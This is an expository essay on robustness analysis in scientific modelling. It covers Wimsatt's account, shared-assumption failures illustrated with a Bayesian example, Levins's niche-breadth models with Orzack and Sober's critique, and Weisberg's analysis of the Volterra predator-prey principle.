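# Robustness analysis and its failure under shared assumptions

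## What robustness analysis is and why independence matters

Robustness analysis means varying the assumptions or methods behind a result to see whether the result still holds. Suppose a biologist looks at a cell through a light microscope and sees a dark speck. The speck may belong to the cell, or a flaw in the lens may have produced it. The biologist then looks at the cell with an electron microscope, which forms its image with electrons instead of light, and finds a speck in the same place. The flawed lens cannot explain the second speck, so the cell better explains both. *Robustness and Independent Evidence* (Stegenga and Menon 2017) quotes the philosopher Ian Hacking, who found such agreement persuasive because different kinds of microscope rely on "essentially unrelated chunks of physics".

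Scientists who work with mathematical models reason in a similar way. A model of a city or a fish population leaves most things out and includes some things its makers know to be false, so any result may come from the simplifications. In 1966 the population biologist Richard Levins proposed that modellers treat one problem with several models, each simplified differently, and look for truth at the "intersection of independent lies". The philosophers William Wimsatt and Michael Weisberg later developed the idea into a general account of scientific reasoning. Their critics replied that models can agree because they share a false assumption, in which case the agreement gives false confidence. Much of the dispute is about what "independent" means and how often real models and methods are independent.

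### Parameter, structural and representational robustness

*Robustness analysis* (Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen 2023) describes robustness analysis among modellers as a deliberate search. The modeller starts with a model and one of its implications, changes the model, and checks whether the implication still follows. *The Robust Volterra Principle* (Weisberg and Reisman 2008) distinguishes three kinds of robustness according to what the modeller changes. A well-known model of residential segregation illustrates all three.

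The economist Thomas Schelling published the model in 1971. Dimes and nickels stand for two groups of people, and the squares of a chessboard stand for places to live. *Segregation That No One Seeks* (Muldoon, Smith and Weisberg, 2012) sets out the rules. A coin stays put if at least 30% of its neighbours are of its own kind, which means three out of a full eight. Otherwise it moves to the nearest empty square. Each move changes both the neighbourhood the coin leaves and the one it enters, so one move can set off many others. The process stops when every coin meets its threshold. By then the board has almost always separated into large blocks of one kind, even though the rule lets a coin stay when most of its neighbours are of the other kind.

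A result has parameter robustness if it still holds when the modeller changes numerical values. In Schelling's model, that could mean using a larger board or a larger population. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (2025) lists other quantities that are easy to vary, including population density, the 30% threshold, neighbourhood size and the ratio of the two groups.

A result is structurally robust if it still holds when the modeller changes the model's assumptions. Muldoon and colleagues made a drastic change by reversing the agents' preference. Their agents came in three types, and an agent stayed put only if its own type made up no more than a third of the agents within a set radius. They placed 498 agents on a grid of 35 by 35 cells and ran the model 100 times at each radius, from 1 cell up to 24.5. Segregation still appeared at most radii. Below a radius of 4.5, the clusters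 were tiny and did not last, and segregation disappeared when the radius covered the whole grid.

A result is representationally robust if it still holds when the modeller replaces the whole modelling framework. Schelling's board simulates segregation move by move. In 2004 the economist Junfu Zhang treated the same problem mathematically, without simulation, and also found segregation. Houkes and colleagues think this kind of robustness should count for more, because models from different frameworks are more plausibly independent, but they add that examples are hard to find.

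The reversed model also shows that a robust result doesn't necessarily support the original explanation for it. Segregation still occurs, but Muldoon and colleagues attribute it to agents of one type having similar information about their surroundings, which is quite different from the process in Schelling's original model.

### Wimsatt's general account

Models are only one application. Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, gathered a wide range of scientific and everyday practices under the name of robustness analysis. Each of them, on this account, involves four procedures:

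1. Analyse a variety of independent processes of derivation, identification or measurement.
2. Look for whatever stays the same across their results.
3. Determine how far the sameness extends and on what conditions it depends.
4. Explain any relevant failures.

When results agree, it is easy to stop there and neglect their scope and the cases where they fail. In the reversed Schelling model, these are the most informative part, because segregation disappears at the largest radii, which suggests that partial information causes the segregation.

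The practices on Wimsatt's list vary widely. People detect a table by sight and by touch. Experimenters produce one phenomenon with different procedures, and theorists derive one theorem from different sets of axioms. Psychologists check whether different tests rank the same people in the same order. Other researchers look for large-scale regularities that hold whatever the small-scale parts are doing. Wimsatt also includes disagreement. If two instruments measure the same object and their readings differ, the difference is evidence about the instruments that a scientist can use to recalibrate them.

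For Wimsatt, all the practices on this list serve to separate the real from the illusory, or the object under study from the artefacts of a particular way of looking at it. We see the edges of a table in roughly the same places as we feel them, and few illusions could mislead both senses so consistently. This test of reality is fallible, since an illusion can pass it and something real can fail it. One of Wimsatt's own examples is of a real object that failed. Scientists combined many satellite pictures of Mars so that random noise would average out and the planet's fixed features would stand out. Deimos, one of the planet's moons, was never in the same place twice, so it averaged out along with the noise. The scientists recovered it only because they already knew it was there and could adjust the program to find it.

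Philosophers still disagree about whether robustness analysis should treat models and experiments alike. Stegenga and Menon restrict their analysis to empirical evidence and set models aside, whereas *The Unity of Robustness* argues that agreement among models is as valuable as agreement among experiments. The general idea is well established in scientific practice in any case. *Characterizing the Robustness of Science* (Soler, Trizio and colleagues, 2012) treats Wimsatt's paper as the starting point for later work, and reports that reviewers often delay publication of scientific papers until the authors supply another derivation of the same result.

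### Arguments in series and in parallel

Wimsatt uses arithmetic from the engineering theory of reliability to explain why several routes to a conclusion are better than one good route. Suppose each step in an argument has a small probability p of being wrong, and errors at different steps are independent. An argument with m steps in series succeeds only if every step does, so it is less reliable than its weakest step. Its probability of success is (1 − p)^m. With p = 0.05, an argument of ten steps succeeds about 60% of the time and an argument of fifty steps about 8% of the time.

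Suppose that m independent routes lead to the same conclusion, each fails with probability p, and the conclusion stands if any one of them is sound. The probability that they all fail is p^m, which can be small even when each route is unreliable. If each fails 30% of the time, the probability that five of them all fail is 0.3^5 = 0.00243, or about one in 400. As long as p is less than 1, every additional route lowers this probability, so the conclusion is more secure than any single route could make it.

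Wimsatt used the two formulas to defend what the physicist Richard Feynman called the "Babylonian" approach to theorizing, in which many results support each other and none is the official starting point. Feynman contrasted it with a "Greek" approach, which derives everything from a few axioms. Converting a Babylonian theory into a Greek one removes redundant assumptions, which makes the remaining derivations longer and leaves fewer alternative routes. Both changes make failure more likely. A false assumption also does less damage in a Babylonian theory, because the failure spreads only until it reaches a result that has support from elsewhere.

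### Illusory robustness

The parallel formula multiplies probabilities, which is valid only if the routes fail independently. Wimsatt therefore requires at least partial independence among the processes that agree. When investigators wrongly presume independence on weak evidence, the result is what Wimsatt calls illusory robustness, or pseudorobustness. One example is the criticism that agreement among IQ scales is poor evidence that they measure intelligence if the tests are not truly independent. Another is a family of biological models that contained the same mistakes about selection between groups. Wimsatt warns that such failures are hard to detect and that the best investigators can overlook them for a long time.

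In the 1950s and 1960s, as Stegenga and Menon recount, cell biologists saw a new structure inside bacteria, the mesosome, and took it for an organelle. They saw it with both electron and light microscopes, after several different chemical treatments to preserve the cells, and apparently in living bacteria too, with a special stain. Biochemists purified mesosomes and spent years, into the 1970s, trying to find out what they did. Most scientists now regard the mesosome as an artefact. New methods of preserving bacteria helped to change their minds, because whether mesosomes appeared depended on how researchers had prepared the sample. Although the two kinds of microscope were different, using both did not protect researchers against an error introduced during sample preparation.

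Real cases have less independence than the arithmetic assumes, according to Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*. In the 1820s the botanist Robert Brown saw pollen grains jiggling in water, and then saw powdered minerals do the same. Scientists treat these as usefully diverse experiments. Yet they share the water, the lighting and the way of suspending the particles, so anyone who learned that one was misleading would have reason to doubt the other. Schupbach concludes that when scientists call their methods diverse, they cannot mean that the methods fail independently. Margherita Harris argued in 2021 that probabilistic independence fails in most, if not all, cases of agreement between models.

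Stegenga and Menon are somewhat more permissive about shared assumptions. They argue that two methods can both depend on wave optics without harm, since nobody seriously doubts it. A shared assumption causes trouble when there is a real chance that it is false, because the methods' agreement may then come from the false assumption. They are stricter about how evidence must differ, because evidence from different materials and theories can still lack the probabilistic independence that the argument needs. In some such cases, two pieces of evidence together support a hypothesis less than each does alone.

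### What a shared failure costs

The probability that every route fails, p^m, is not the probability that the conclusion is false, which also depends on how plausible the conclusion was to begin with. Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in light of evidence, combines p^m with that initial plausibility.

Suppose a hypothesis H has a prior probability of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1. Each model is sure to give a particular result if H is true, and gives it with probability 0.3 if H is false. One model's result is therefore 1/0.3, or about 3.3, times as probable if H is true as if H is false. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the prior odds by it gives updated odds of about 3.3 to 1, or a probability of about 0.77.

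Suppose next that five models all give the result, and that they are conditionally independent, meaning that once we know whether H is true, learning one model's result does not change the probability of another's. All five are certain to give the result if H is true, and they all give it with probability 0.3^5 = 0.00243 if H is false, as in the parallel formula. The likelihood ratio is 1/0.00243, about 412, and the probability of H rises to 0.998. Stegenga and Menon derive the general rule that under conditional independence the likelihood ratios of separate pieces of evidence multiply, so each further piece of favourable evidence strengthens the case.

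Now suppose the models share an assumption. The shared-failure probability, s, is the probability that this assumption is false in a way that makes every model give the result whether or not H is true. Here s is 0.2. If H is true, nothing changes, since the models would have given the result anyway. If H is false, n models can agree in two ways. The shared assumption forces them all to the result with probability s. Otherwise, with probability 1 − s, they agree only if each goes wrong independently, which has probability 0.3^n. The total probability of agreement when H is false is therefore s + (1 − s) × 0.3^n, and the likelihood ratio is 1 divided by that sum.

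For one model the sum is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the likelihood ratio is about 2.3. For five models it is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.00243, or about 0.202, and the likelihood ratio is about 4.95.

| Models that agree | Likelihood ratio, independent | Probability of H | Likelihood ratio, s = 0.2 | Probability of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3 | 0.77 | 2.3 | 0.69 |
| 2 | 11 | 0.92 | 3.7 | 0.79 |
| 3 | 37 | 0.97 | 4.5 | 0.82 |
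| 5 | 412 | 0.998 | 4.95 | 0.83 |
| 10 | about 169,000 | 0.99999 | 5.0 | 0.83 |

However many models the researcher adds, the likelihood ratio never exceeds 1/s, which is 5 here, and the probability of H never exceeds 5/6, or about 0.83. As n grows, 0.3^n shrinks towards zero but s stays the same, because adding models makes it less likely that they all went wrong separately without changing the chance that they all went wrong together. If five models agree and H is false, the probability that the shared assumption caused the agreement is 0.2/0.202, or 99%, and in that case a sixth model with the same assumption would agree too.

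The ceiling remains even if each model is as reliable as in the independent case. The shared assumption raises each model's overall error rate from 0.3 to 0.44, but if its separate error rate drops to 0.125, the overall rate returns to 0.3. A single model then has the same likelihood ratio as in the independent case, 3.3, and the ceiling for any number of models is still 5.

A researcher can raise the ceiling by finding independent evidence for the shared assumption, which lowers s. With s = 0.01, the ceiling rises to 100. The alternative is to find a method that doesn't rely on the assumption. Adding one such method to the five models, with the same 0.3 chance of error, raises the likelihood ratio from 4.95 to 16.5 and the probability of H to 0.94. Any number of further models that share the assumption would raise them less. Houkes and colleagues allow that using a large number of modelling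 frameworks may ease the worry, since the frameworks are unlikely all to share the same assumption, but they add that "there is no strength in numbers here per se".

Agreement under a shared assumption still has some value, since in the example it raises the probability of H from 0.5 to 0.83. *Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts the criticism of independence and defends this more modest benefit. Models that are not independent can raise confidence in a result, but high absolute confidence requires the modeller to show that every false assumption is independent. Agreement alone cannot show this. In the example, all five models agree with probability 0.50 if there is no chance of a shared failure and with probability 0.60 if s is 0.2, so unanimity is, if anything, slight evidence that the models share a fault.

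## Levins's theorem on niche breadth and the first objections

Levins's proposal responded to a practical difficulty in combining two branches of biology that had developed separately but were merging by the 1960s. Population geneticists followed gene frequencies within one species and usually assumed a constant environment. Population ecologists followed several species in a changing environment but treated each species as genetically uniform, so nothing in their models evolved. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) pointed to growing evidence that evolution and changes in population size happen on similar timescales, so biologists had to study them together.

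One response would be to build a model that includes everything, which Levins guessed might need 100 simultaneous partial differential equations. Biologists would have to measure hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime. Computers of the day couldn't solve the equations, and any solution would be an expression too complicated to mean anything to its readers. Faster computers have since made large systems of equations easier to solve but no easier to understand.

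Biologists therefore have to simplify, and which simplifications are acceptable depends on the question. The founders of population genetics, J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, all assumed a constant environment, though they knew that real environments vary. They were asking whether weak natural selection could account for evolution. A selection pressure that varies between 0.001 and 0.01 has an effect between those of the two constant pressures, so they lost little by leaving out the variation. But the same assumption would be useless for studying the effects of environmental variation.

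Levins thought that no model could maximise generality, realism and precision at once, and he preferred to give up precision. His models often specified only that one quantity rises or falls with another. Even so, they contained artificial assumptions, and it is often unclear which features of a mathematical model represent the world and which are artefacts of such assumptions. Levins contrasted this with a map, where everyone knows that distances correspond to distances on the ground, that the colours are arbitrary, and that the fibres visible under a microscope are only part of the paper.

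This is why Levins wanted several models, "each with different simplifications but with a common biological assumption". He used the term "robust theorem" for a result that these models share. Since he wanted them to have a biological assumption in common, he never proposed that they should be independent in every respect.

### Three models of niche breadth

Levins's main example is the proposition that species in an uncertain environment evolve broad niches and tend toward polymorphism. A species has a broad niche if it does reasonably well across a wide range of conditions, and a population is polymorphic if it contains several distinct types. Uncertainty here mostly means change over time. A fine patchwork of habitats is diverse but not uncertain, because every individual meets every kind of patch.

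The fitness-set model has two kinds of environment. Each type of organism is fittest under one set of conditions, and its fitness falls as conditions depart from them. The fitness curves all have the same height and shape but peak under different conditions. Levins plots each type as a point on a graph, with its fitness in environment 1 on one axis and in environment 2 on the other. These points make up the fitness set. A population that mixes two types lies on the straight line between them, because its fitness in each environment is the average of theirs.

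The outcome then depends on how growth accumulates. Let p be the proportion of environment 1, and let W₁ and W₂ be a population's fitness in the two environments. In a fine patchwork, every individual experiences both environments, so the population grows at the rate pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. If the environment changes from one generation to the next, the growth rates of successive generations multiply, and the average rate per generation is W₁^p × W₂^(1−p).

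To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose that environment 1 makes up 60% of the total, each specialist leaves 2 offspring in its own environment and 0.2 in the other, and an intermediate type leaves 0.8 in both.

| Population | Offspring in environment 1 | Offspring in environment 2 | Growth rate in a patchwork | Growth rate if conditions change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
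| Specialist in environment 1 | 2 | 0.2 | 1.28 | 0.80 |
| Specialist in environment 2 | 0.2 | 2 | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Intermediate type | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Equal mixture of the specialists | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 |

In the patchwork, the specialist in the more common environment does best, growing by 28% a generation. When conditions change over time, the same specialist shrinks by 20% a generation, because one bad generation more than cancels two doublings. The mixture then does best, growing by 10% a generation. A diverse environment therefore favours specialization unless it is also uncertain, in which case it favours polymorphism.

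This holds only if the environments differ by more than an individual can tolerate. If they are more alike, the intermediate type wins in either case, and the population has no polymorphism. For example, each specialist might leave 2 offspring in its own environment and 1 in the other, while the intermediate type leaves 1.7 in both.

In his next model, Levins allows more than two environments and no longer fixes the shape of the curves. Conditions vary along a continuous scale s, and P(s) is the frequency of each condition. The population's fitness, W(s), can have any shape as long as the area under the curve equals a constant, C, so fitness gained in one condition must be lost in others. In a patchwork, the best policy is to put all the fitness into the most common condition. If conditions change over time, the population grows fastest when it maximizes ∫P(s) log W(s) ds. A little extra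 fitness at s adds to this total in proportion to P(s)/W(s). At the optimum, that ratio must be the same everywhere, since otherwise the population would gain by shifting fitness from one condition to another, so W(s) = C × P(s).

The best strategy therefore divides fitness among conditions in proportion to how often each occurs. With two conditions in proportions of 60 to 40 and a total fitness C of 2, the best division is 1.2 and 0.8. Levins also shows that the logarithm of the best growth rate equals log C minus the information-theoretic uncertainty of the environment. More variable conditions favor a flatter fitness curve and a broader niche. If conditions vary more widely than any one type can cover, polymorphism is best.

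Both models find the population that would grow fastest and leave out inheritance. Levins noticed this shared simplification and added a third model to remove it. In the third model, one gene has two versions, which gives three genotypes: two homozygotes, with two copies of the same version, and a heterozygote, with one of each. The rules of inheritance limit which mixtures can occur. On the graph, the possible populations lie on a curve that joins the two homozygotes and bends halfway toward the heterozygote. Levins then used Fisher's result that, under fairly general conditions, selection moves a population toward the gene frequencies with the highest average log fitness.

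In a fine patchwork, this one-gene model allows polymorphism only if the heterozygote is fitter on average, a condition unrelated to spreading risk. If each individual lives in only one of the two environments, polymorphism can be best even without that advantage, as long as neither environment is too rare. But Levins's graph of this case has two favoured gene frequencies, one polymorphic and one specialized, so even in his own example uncertainty does not guarantee a broad niche.

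Each of the main simplifications is absent from at least one of the three models. The fixed-area model allows more than two environments, and the one-gene model includes inheritance. Every model makes at least one of these two simplifications, so Levins never checked whether the theorem holds for genes in a continuous range of conditions. All three models calculate growth under uncertainty by multiplying across conditions or, equivalently, averaging logarithms, and most of the results in the table above depend on this rule. None of the models makes an organism's fitness depend on crowding or on how common its type is.

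### Agreement from a shared artefact

Levins set beside this a theorem that he considered not to be robust. According to it, species with a high intrinsic rate of increase have smaller populations on average. Biologists can derive it from the logistic equation, a standard model of population growth:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

Here x is the size of the population, r is its intrinsic rate of increase, and K is the number that the environment can support. In 1965 the biologist Egbert Leigh derived the same result from a very different model, with many predator and prey species and no K. Someone who counted agreeing models would have found this encouraging.

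Levins asked instead why the models agreed. In the logistic equation, r multiplies the whole right-hand side. Suppose K is 1,000 and r is 0.5. A population of 500 then grows at a rate of 125 per unit of time, and a population of 1,500 shrinks at a rate of 375. Doubling r doubles both rates, so a high r speeds up crashes as well as recoveries. Levins traced both derivations to this property. Nobody intended this property when they defined r as a rate of increase, and whether real populations have it depends on how they use their resources.

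He also found a small change that reverses the result. Subtracting a term px from the right-hand side represents predators that remove a fixed proportion, p, of the population. Setting the growth rate to zero gives a steady population of K(1 − p/r), which rises with r. If p is 0.25, the steady population is 500 when r is 0.5 and 750 when r is 1. Levins concluded that the theorem was interesting but fragile, and that biologists could not assert it as fact.

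The paper that introduced robust theorems also contains a case of two dissimilar models agreeing because of a shared artefact. Levins discovered the artefact by working out which assumption produced the result in each model and asking whether anyone had a biological reason to believe that assumption, not by collecting more models that agreed.

### Orzack and Sober's objections

The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober gave the method its first detailed criticism in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building* (1993). They asked what follows when every model in a set implies a result, R, and distinguished three situations.

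If biologists know that one of the models is true, but not which one, and every model implies R, then they can validly deduce that R is true. But they seldom know that a set of models includes a true one.

Suppose instead that they know every model is false. This is closer to Levins's case, since nobody believes that all fitness curves have the same shape or that a single gene controls a species' niche. False assumptions can imply a true conclusion or a false one, so R may be false even if every model implies it. Levins, for example, declined to believe the growth-rate theorem although two false models implied it.

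In the remaining case, nobody knows whether any of the models is true. Their agreement then shows that R is true if one of them is, but it doesn't prove R.

A worry about evidence motivates this classification. A biologist who derives R from a second model has done some mathematics without observing any animals. If the second derivation made R more probable as a claim about nature, it would confirm R without data, which would be strange. Orzack and Sober suggested that agreement between models might reflect only something the modelling frameworks have in common, rather than anything about the world.

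They also doubted that anyone could define "independent" in Levins's phrase about independent lies. Schupbach's *Robustness, Diversity of Evidence, and Probabilistic Independence* reports two definitions they considered and rejected. On a statistical definition, one model's result should give no information about another's. But Levins requires the models to share a biological assumption, which in their words "guarantees that the models under consideration are not independent". If that assumption produces R, finding R in one model gives us a reason to expect it in the next.

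Models are logically independent if the truth or falsity of one leaves that of the others open. Models with contrary simplifications fail this test. For example, if a model that assumes random mating is true, a model that assumes animals prefer mates like themselves must be false. Later philosophers have tried weaker definitions in terms of probability. Orzack and Sober themselves judged that robustness "lacks proper definition" (quoted in Bycroft 2010, *Going Outside the Model*).

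### Levins's reply

Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, objected to sorting models into true and false ones. A useful model is partly true and partly false, he argued, and the aim is to find out what follows from the true part. He therefore divided each model in two. C is the common core, which appears in every model. Levins describes it as the relationships that modellers are confident of or want to test. V₁, V₂ and so on are the variable parts, which modellers add for convenience or because each may hold in some cases. If letters written together mean "and" and a plus sign means "or", the argument has four steps:

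1. The core implies R with each variable part: CV₁ ⇒ R, CV₂ ⇒ R, and so on.
2. The core therefore implies R as long as at least one of the variable parts holds: C(V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + …) ⇒ R.
3. If the variable parts exhaust the admissible alternatives, one of them must hold: V₁ + V₂ + V₃ + … = 1.
4. The core therefore implies R by itself: C ⇒ R.

Suppose the only open question is whether animals mate at random. If the core yields R either way, a biologist studying R doesn't need to know how they mate. The contrary assumptions that were a problem for the logical definition of independence are an advantage here, because together they cover every possibility. For Levins, the method's purpose is to find "how much we can get away with not knowing" while still understanding the system.

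Modellers can rarely list every alternative. When the variable parts cover a wide range of plausible alternatives but not all of them, Levins claims only that C usually implies R. He admits that this is not an exciting theorem but thinks it may be good biology. He holds that the method needs observation to reach the truth. Biologists use observation to choose the core and the plausible variable parts, and to test the core's predictions. Concluding that R is generally true also requires confidence in C.

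### How far the reply succeeds

The two sides disagree less about the charge of confirmation without data than their tone suggests. If C is true and the variable parts exhaust the alternatives, then one of the models is true, and in that case Orzack and Sober accept the inference. Levins's argument supports the conditional claim that C implies R. Because this is a claim about logical consequence, mathematical work is the right kind of evidence for it. Weisberg later built the same conditional form into his definition of a robust theorem. Finding out whether C is true of any real population requires observation. Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, likewise concludes that agreement among derivations does not confirm anything empirically unless something else connects the models' results to evidence.

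The requirement to exhaust the alternatives is harder to meet. In the niche example, the variable parts include identical fitness curves, a fixed area under the curve and a single gene with two versions. None of these is literally true of a real species, so the three don't include the true alternative, and step 3 fails. This leaves an inductive argument that R will probably hold in the real setting because it held in three false ones. Its strength depends on how well those three represent the settings that nobody modelled.

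There is some reason to doubt that modellers choose a representative set of models. Taylor (2000), in *Socio-ecological webs and sites of sociality*, argues that nature does not determine which models scientists compare. Scientists borrow ideas from other fields, and many, including Levins, prefer equations they can solve and understand. A set of categories can remain plausible for decades while people hardly consider the alternatives. For example, Taylor says that geneticists had for seventy years built models from idealized genotypes with assigned fitness values, which made it difficult to include how an organism's traits develop during its life. If nobody can solve the models in which R fails, agreement among the solvable ones will make R look more robust than it is.

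Another problem is that C can include simplifications. Levins describes the core as what biologists believe or want to test, and the variable parts as what they add for convenience. A simplification that appears in every model was added for convenience but never varies, so it ends up in C. In the growth-rate example, the core included the property that a high r speeds up crashes. "C implies R" may be correct for that core, but it does not support the theorem as a claim about fast-growing species, because part of C is an artefact. The notation does not show which parts of C are artefacts, so a modeller has to examine everything the models share and ask which parts have evidence behind them, as Levins did in 1966.

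The conditional claim is still useful, even when it leads to a failed prediction. Suppose biologists derive R from a core, look for it in nature and do not find it. If they derived R from only one model, the fault may lie in a simplification, but if R follows under many different simplifications, they have more reason to blame the core.

Plutynski (2006), in *Strategies of model building in population genetics*, defends Levins with a case in which a derivation from unrealistic assumptions became part of an empirical test. In 1968 the geneticist Motoo Kimura considered neutral mutations, which have no effect on fitness. In a population of N individuals, each with two copies of a gene, 2Nu such mutations appear every generation, where u is the mutation rate. Each has a 1/(2N) chance of eventually spreading to the whole population. Multiplying the two gives u, so neutral changes accumulate at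 the mutation rate, whatever the size of the population.

In 1991 John McDonald and Martin Kreitman used this theory to test for selection in fruit flies. They counted the changes in one gene that alter the resulting protein and the silent changes that do not. If all the changes were neutral, the ratio of the two kinds should be the same between species as within a species. They found proportionally more protein-altering changes between species, and inferred that natural selection had favoured some of them.

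Sober answered Plutynski that using models as proofs of principle belongs to discovery, not justification. Plutynski replied that one derivation can serve both purposes, as Kimura's did. That seems right, although McDonald and Kreitman used the derivation to decide what to compare and got their evidence against neutrality from the flies.

### Later work on the niche theorem

Biologists now study Levins's question under the name bet-hedging. Research in that field, including Jon Seger and Jane Brockmann's 1987 review *What is bet-hedging?*, has cast doubt on whether the niche theorem is robust.

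The claim about broad niches has held up better than the claim about polymorphism. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, start from the principle that strategies with less variable fitness can spread in unpredictable environments. The mixed population in the table is an example. It averages fewer offspring per generation than the specialist in environment 1 (1.1 against 1.28), but it grows because it has no bad generations.

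Polymorphism is only one way to achieve this. *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (2008) distinguishes a traditional generalist, which is a single type that copes with any conditions, from a bet-hedging strategy, which produces a variety of specialized individuals. With bet-hedging, one genotype can produce them all, so the population needs no genetic variety.

Suppose that the two specialists in the table breed true, so that each has only offspring like itself, and the population starts with 1,000 of each. After ten generations, six in environment 1 and four in environment 2, about 102 of the first specialist and 1 of the second are left. The mixture has almost disappeared, and the survivors are declining. A third genotype, half of whose offspring develop into each kind of specialist, would have grown from 1,000 to about 2,600 over the same period.

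In the fitness-set model, the mixture grew by 10% only because the model held the proportions of the two types fixed, and it included no mechanism for restoring them after each generation. Whether they are restored depends on how organisms inherit their type, and Levins varied that assumption in only one of his three models. Uncertainty still favours breadth in this example, but if polymorphism means a lasting mixture of genotypes, the part of the theorem about polymorphism fails when the specialists breed true.

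## The Volterra principle in predator and prey models

Weisberg developed his account of robustness analysis from a different result in ecology, the Volterra principle, which says that a poison that kills both predators and prey raises the average number of prey and lowers the average number of predators. A farmer who sprays a crop pest with something that also kills its predators may therefore end up with more of the pest.

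The principle began as an explanation of fishing records. Ginoux (2018) recounts in *The paradox of Vito Volterra's predator-prey model* that the zoologist Umberto D'Ancona studied catches from three Adriatic ports for the years 1905 to 1923. Sharks and related predators made up a larger share of the catch between 1915 and 1920, when the First World War had reduced fishing. D'Ancona suspected that fishing normally kept predator numbers down and favoured their prey, and asked the mathematician Vito Volterra for a proof, which Volterra published in 1926. In the proof, fishing acts like the poison because it removes both kinds of fish.

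### Deriving the averages

Volterra's model has two equations, which Alfred Lotka also studied independently:

dV/dt = rV − aVP

dP/dt = abVP − mP

V is the number of prey and P the number of predators. Without predators, the prey would grow at the rate r. Each predator catches aV prey per unit of time and produces b new predators for each prey it catches. Predators die at the rate m. When prey are plentiful, predators multiply until they have eaten most of the prey. Then they starve and the prey recover. In the model, this cycle repeats forever, and its size depends on the starting numbers of prey and predators.

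Dividing the first equation by V gives the prey's growth rate per head, r − aP. Over a complete cycle, the number of prey returns to its starting value, so r − aP must average zero, and the average number of predators is r/a. The predators' growth rate per head, abV − m, must also average zero, so the average number of prey is m/(ab).

The growth rate of the prey therefore sets the average number of predators, and the death rate of the predators sets the average number of prey. If r = 1, m = 0.5, a = 0.1 and b = 0.2, the averages are 10 predators and 25 prey. If a steady application of poison lowers r to 0.8 and raises m to 0.7, the averages become 8 predators and 35 prey. The poison kills prey, but it also makes predators die faster, so each predator needs more prey around it to leave enough offspring to replace the dead. The principle assumes that r stays above zero, since otherwise the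 prey would die out even without predators.

### What survives in more realistic models

Prey in this model could multiply without limit if nothing ate them, and predators have unlimited appetites. Weisberg (2006), in *Robustness Analysis*, removed these simplifications in turn. He limited the prey by multiplying r by (1 − V/K), as in the logistic equation. He then limited appetite by replacing the catch aV with c(1 − e^(−aV/c)), which is close to aV when prey are scarce and never exceeds c, the most one predator can catch.

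The table applies the same poison to each model, with invented values for the new quantities. It gives the equilibrium, the sizes at which both populations would stay constant. In Volterra's own model, these are also the average population sizes.

| Model | Prey, before and after poison | Predators, before and after | What the populations do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lotka–Volterra | 25, 35 | 10, 8 | Cycle forever; the starting numbers set the size of the cycle |
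| Limit on prey (K = 100) | 25, 35 | 7.5, 5.2 | Settle at the equilibrium |
| Limit on prey and satiation (K = 100, c = 5) | 35, 60 | 9.1, 5.5 | Settle at the equilibrium |
| The same with a high limit on prey (K = 1,000, c = 5) | 35, 60 | 13.4, 12.9 | Approach one fixed cycle |

In every row the poison leaves more prey and fewer predators, but any limit on the prey, however weak, makes the endless oscillations of Volterra's model die away. Satiation can bring oscillations back, as in the last row, but the populations then approach the same cycle, called a limit cycle, from almost any starting numbers. Ginoux considers this more realistic, since the size of a natural cycle should not depend on how many animals there were at some arbitrary date.

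A modeller who had only Volterra's equations could not have told which of their two striking results was an artefact.

### Weisberg's account of a robust theorem

Weisberg divides the modellers' work into four steps, some of which can happen at the same time. Modellers first examine a varied group of models for a robust property, which is a result that all the models share. They then look for the common structure that produces this property in each model. In the predator–prey case, Weisberg takes this structure from a textbook by the ecologist Joan Roughgarden. The growth rate of the prey mostly controls the number of predators, and the death rate of the predators mostly controls the number of prey.

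So far the work is purely mathematical. Modellers next interpret the mathematics as a claim about animals. The resulting robust theorem is that, other things equal, a general poison will increase the prey and decrease the predators in a system with this structure. Finally, they vary the situation further to find out which conditions break the connection. If they learn enough, they can replace "other things equal" with a list of those conditions.

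A robust theorem is conditional, like Levins's claim, so biologists cannot use it to predict anything about the Adriatic until they know that the fish there have the right structure and that nothing else interferes. Weisberg prefers to settle this by observation, but notes that modellers often use robustness analysis because data are hard to get. As a substitute for observation, he proposes that if a sufficiently varied set of models all have the structure, it is "very likely" that the real phenomenon has a corresponding structure.

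This substitute is the weakest part of the account. Models may all share a structure because their makers copied it from Volterra, and in that case its presence in every model is not evidence that real fish populations have it.

Weisberg has a better answer to Orzack and Sober's charge that robustness analysis confirms claims without data. He writes that robustness analysis "helps to identify robust theorems, but it does not confirm them". For their support he points to what he calls low-level confirmation, which is evidence that a kind of mathematics can represent a kind of phenomenon. Suppose a biologist watches a population for 20 generations and finds that it follows the logistic equation. Predicting that the population will keep doing so is risky, but it is much safer to say that if the population grows logistically, the equation will predict its size, because biologists have already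 used such equations successfully. Robust theorems have the same conditional form, and Weisberg argues that they get their support from the same source.

### A simulation with individual animals

Differential equations describe whole populations rather than individual animals. Weisberg and Reisman therefore tested the principle in two simulations that track each animal, with discrete space and time and an element of chance. One was adapted from *Wolf Sheep Predation*, a standard model in NetLogo's library of simulations.

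In one intermediate version, at least one species died out at every setting that Weisberg and Reisman tried, so they could not compare averages with and without poison. When they added a limit on population size, both species survived and the principle held. They concluded that the principle has representational robustness as well as parameter and structural robustness. They also broadened it to cover any negatively coupled system of two species, that is, one in which more predators mean fewer prey and more prey mean more predators. Other things equal, a general poison in such a system should increase the prey and decrease the predators.

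Houkes and Vaesen object in *Robust!* that Weisberg and Reisman treated the principle as a design requirement instead of testing it. When their simulation failed to show the principle, they changed the simulation and never considered giving up the principle. Building in agreement this way is calibration, so the agreement gives no further reason to believe the result.

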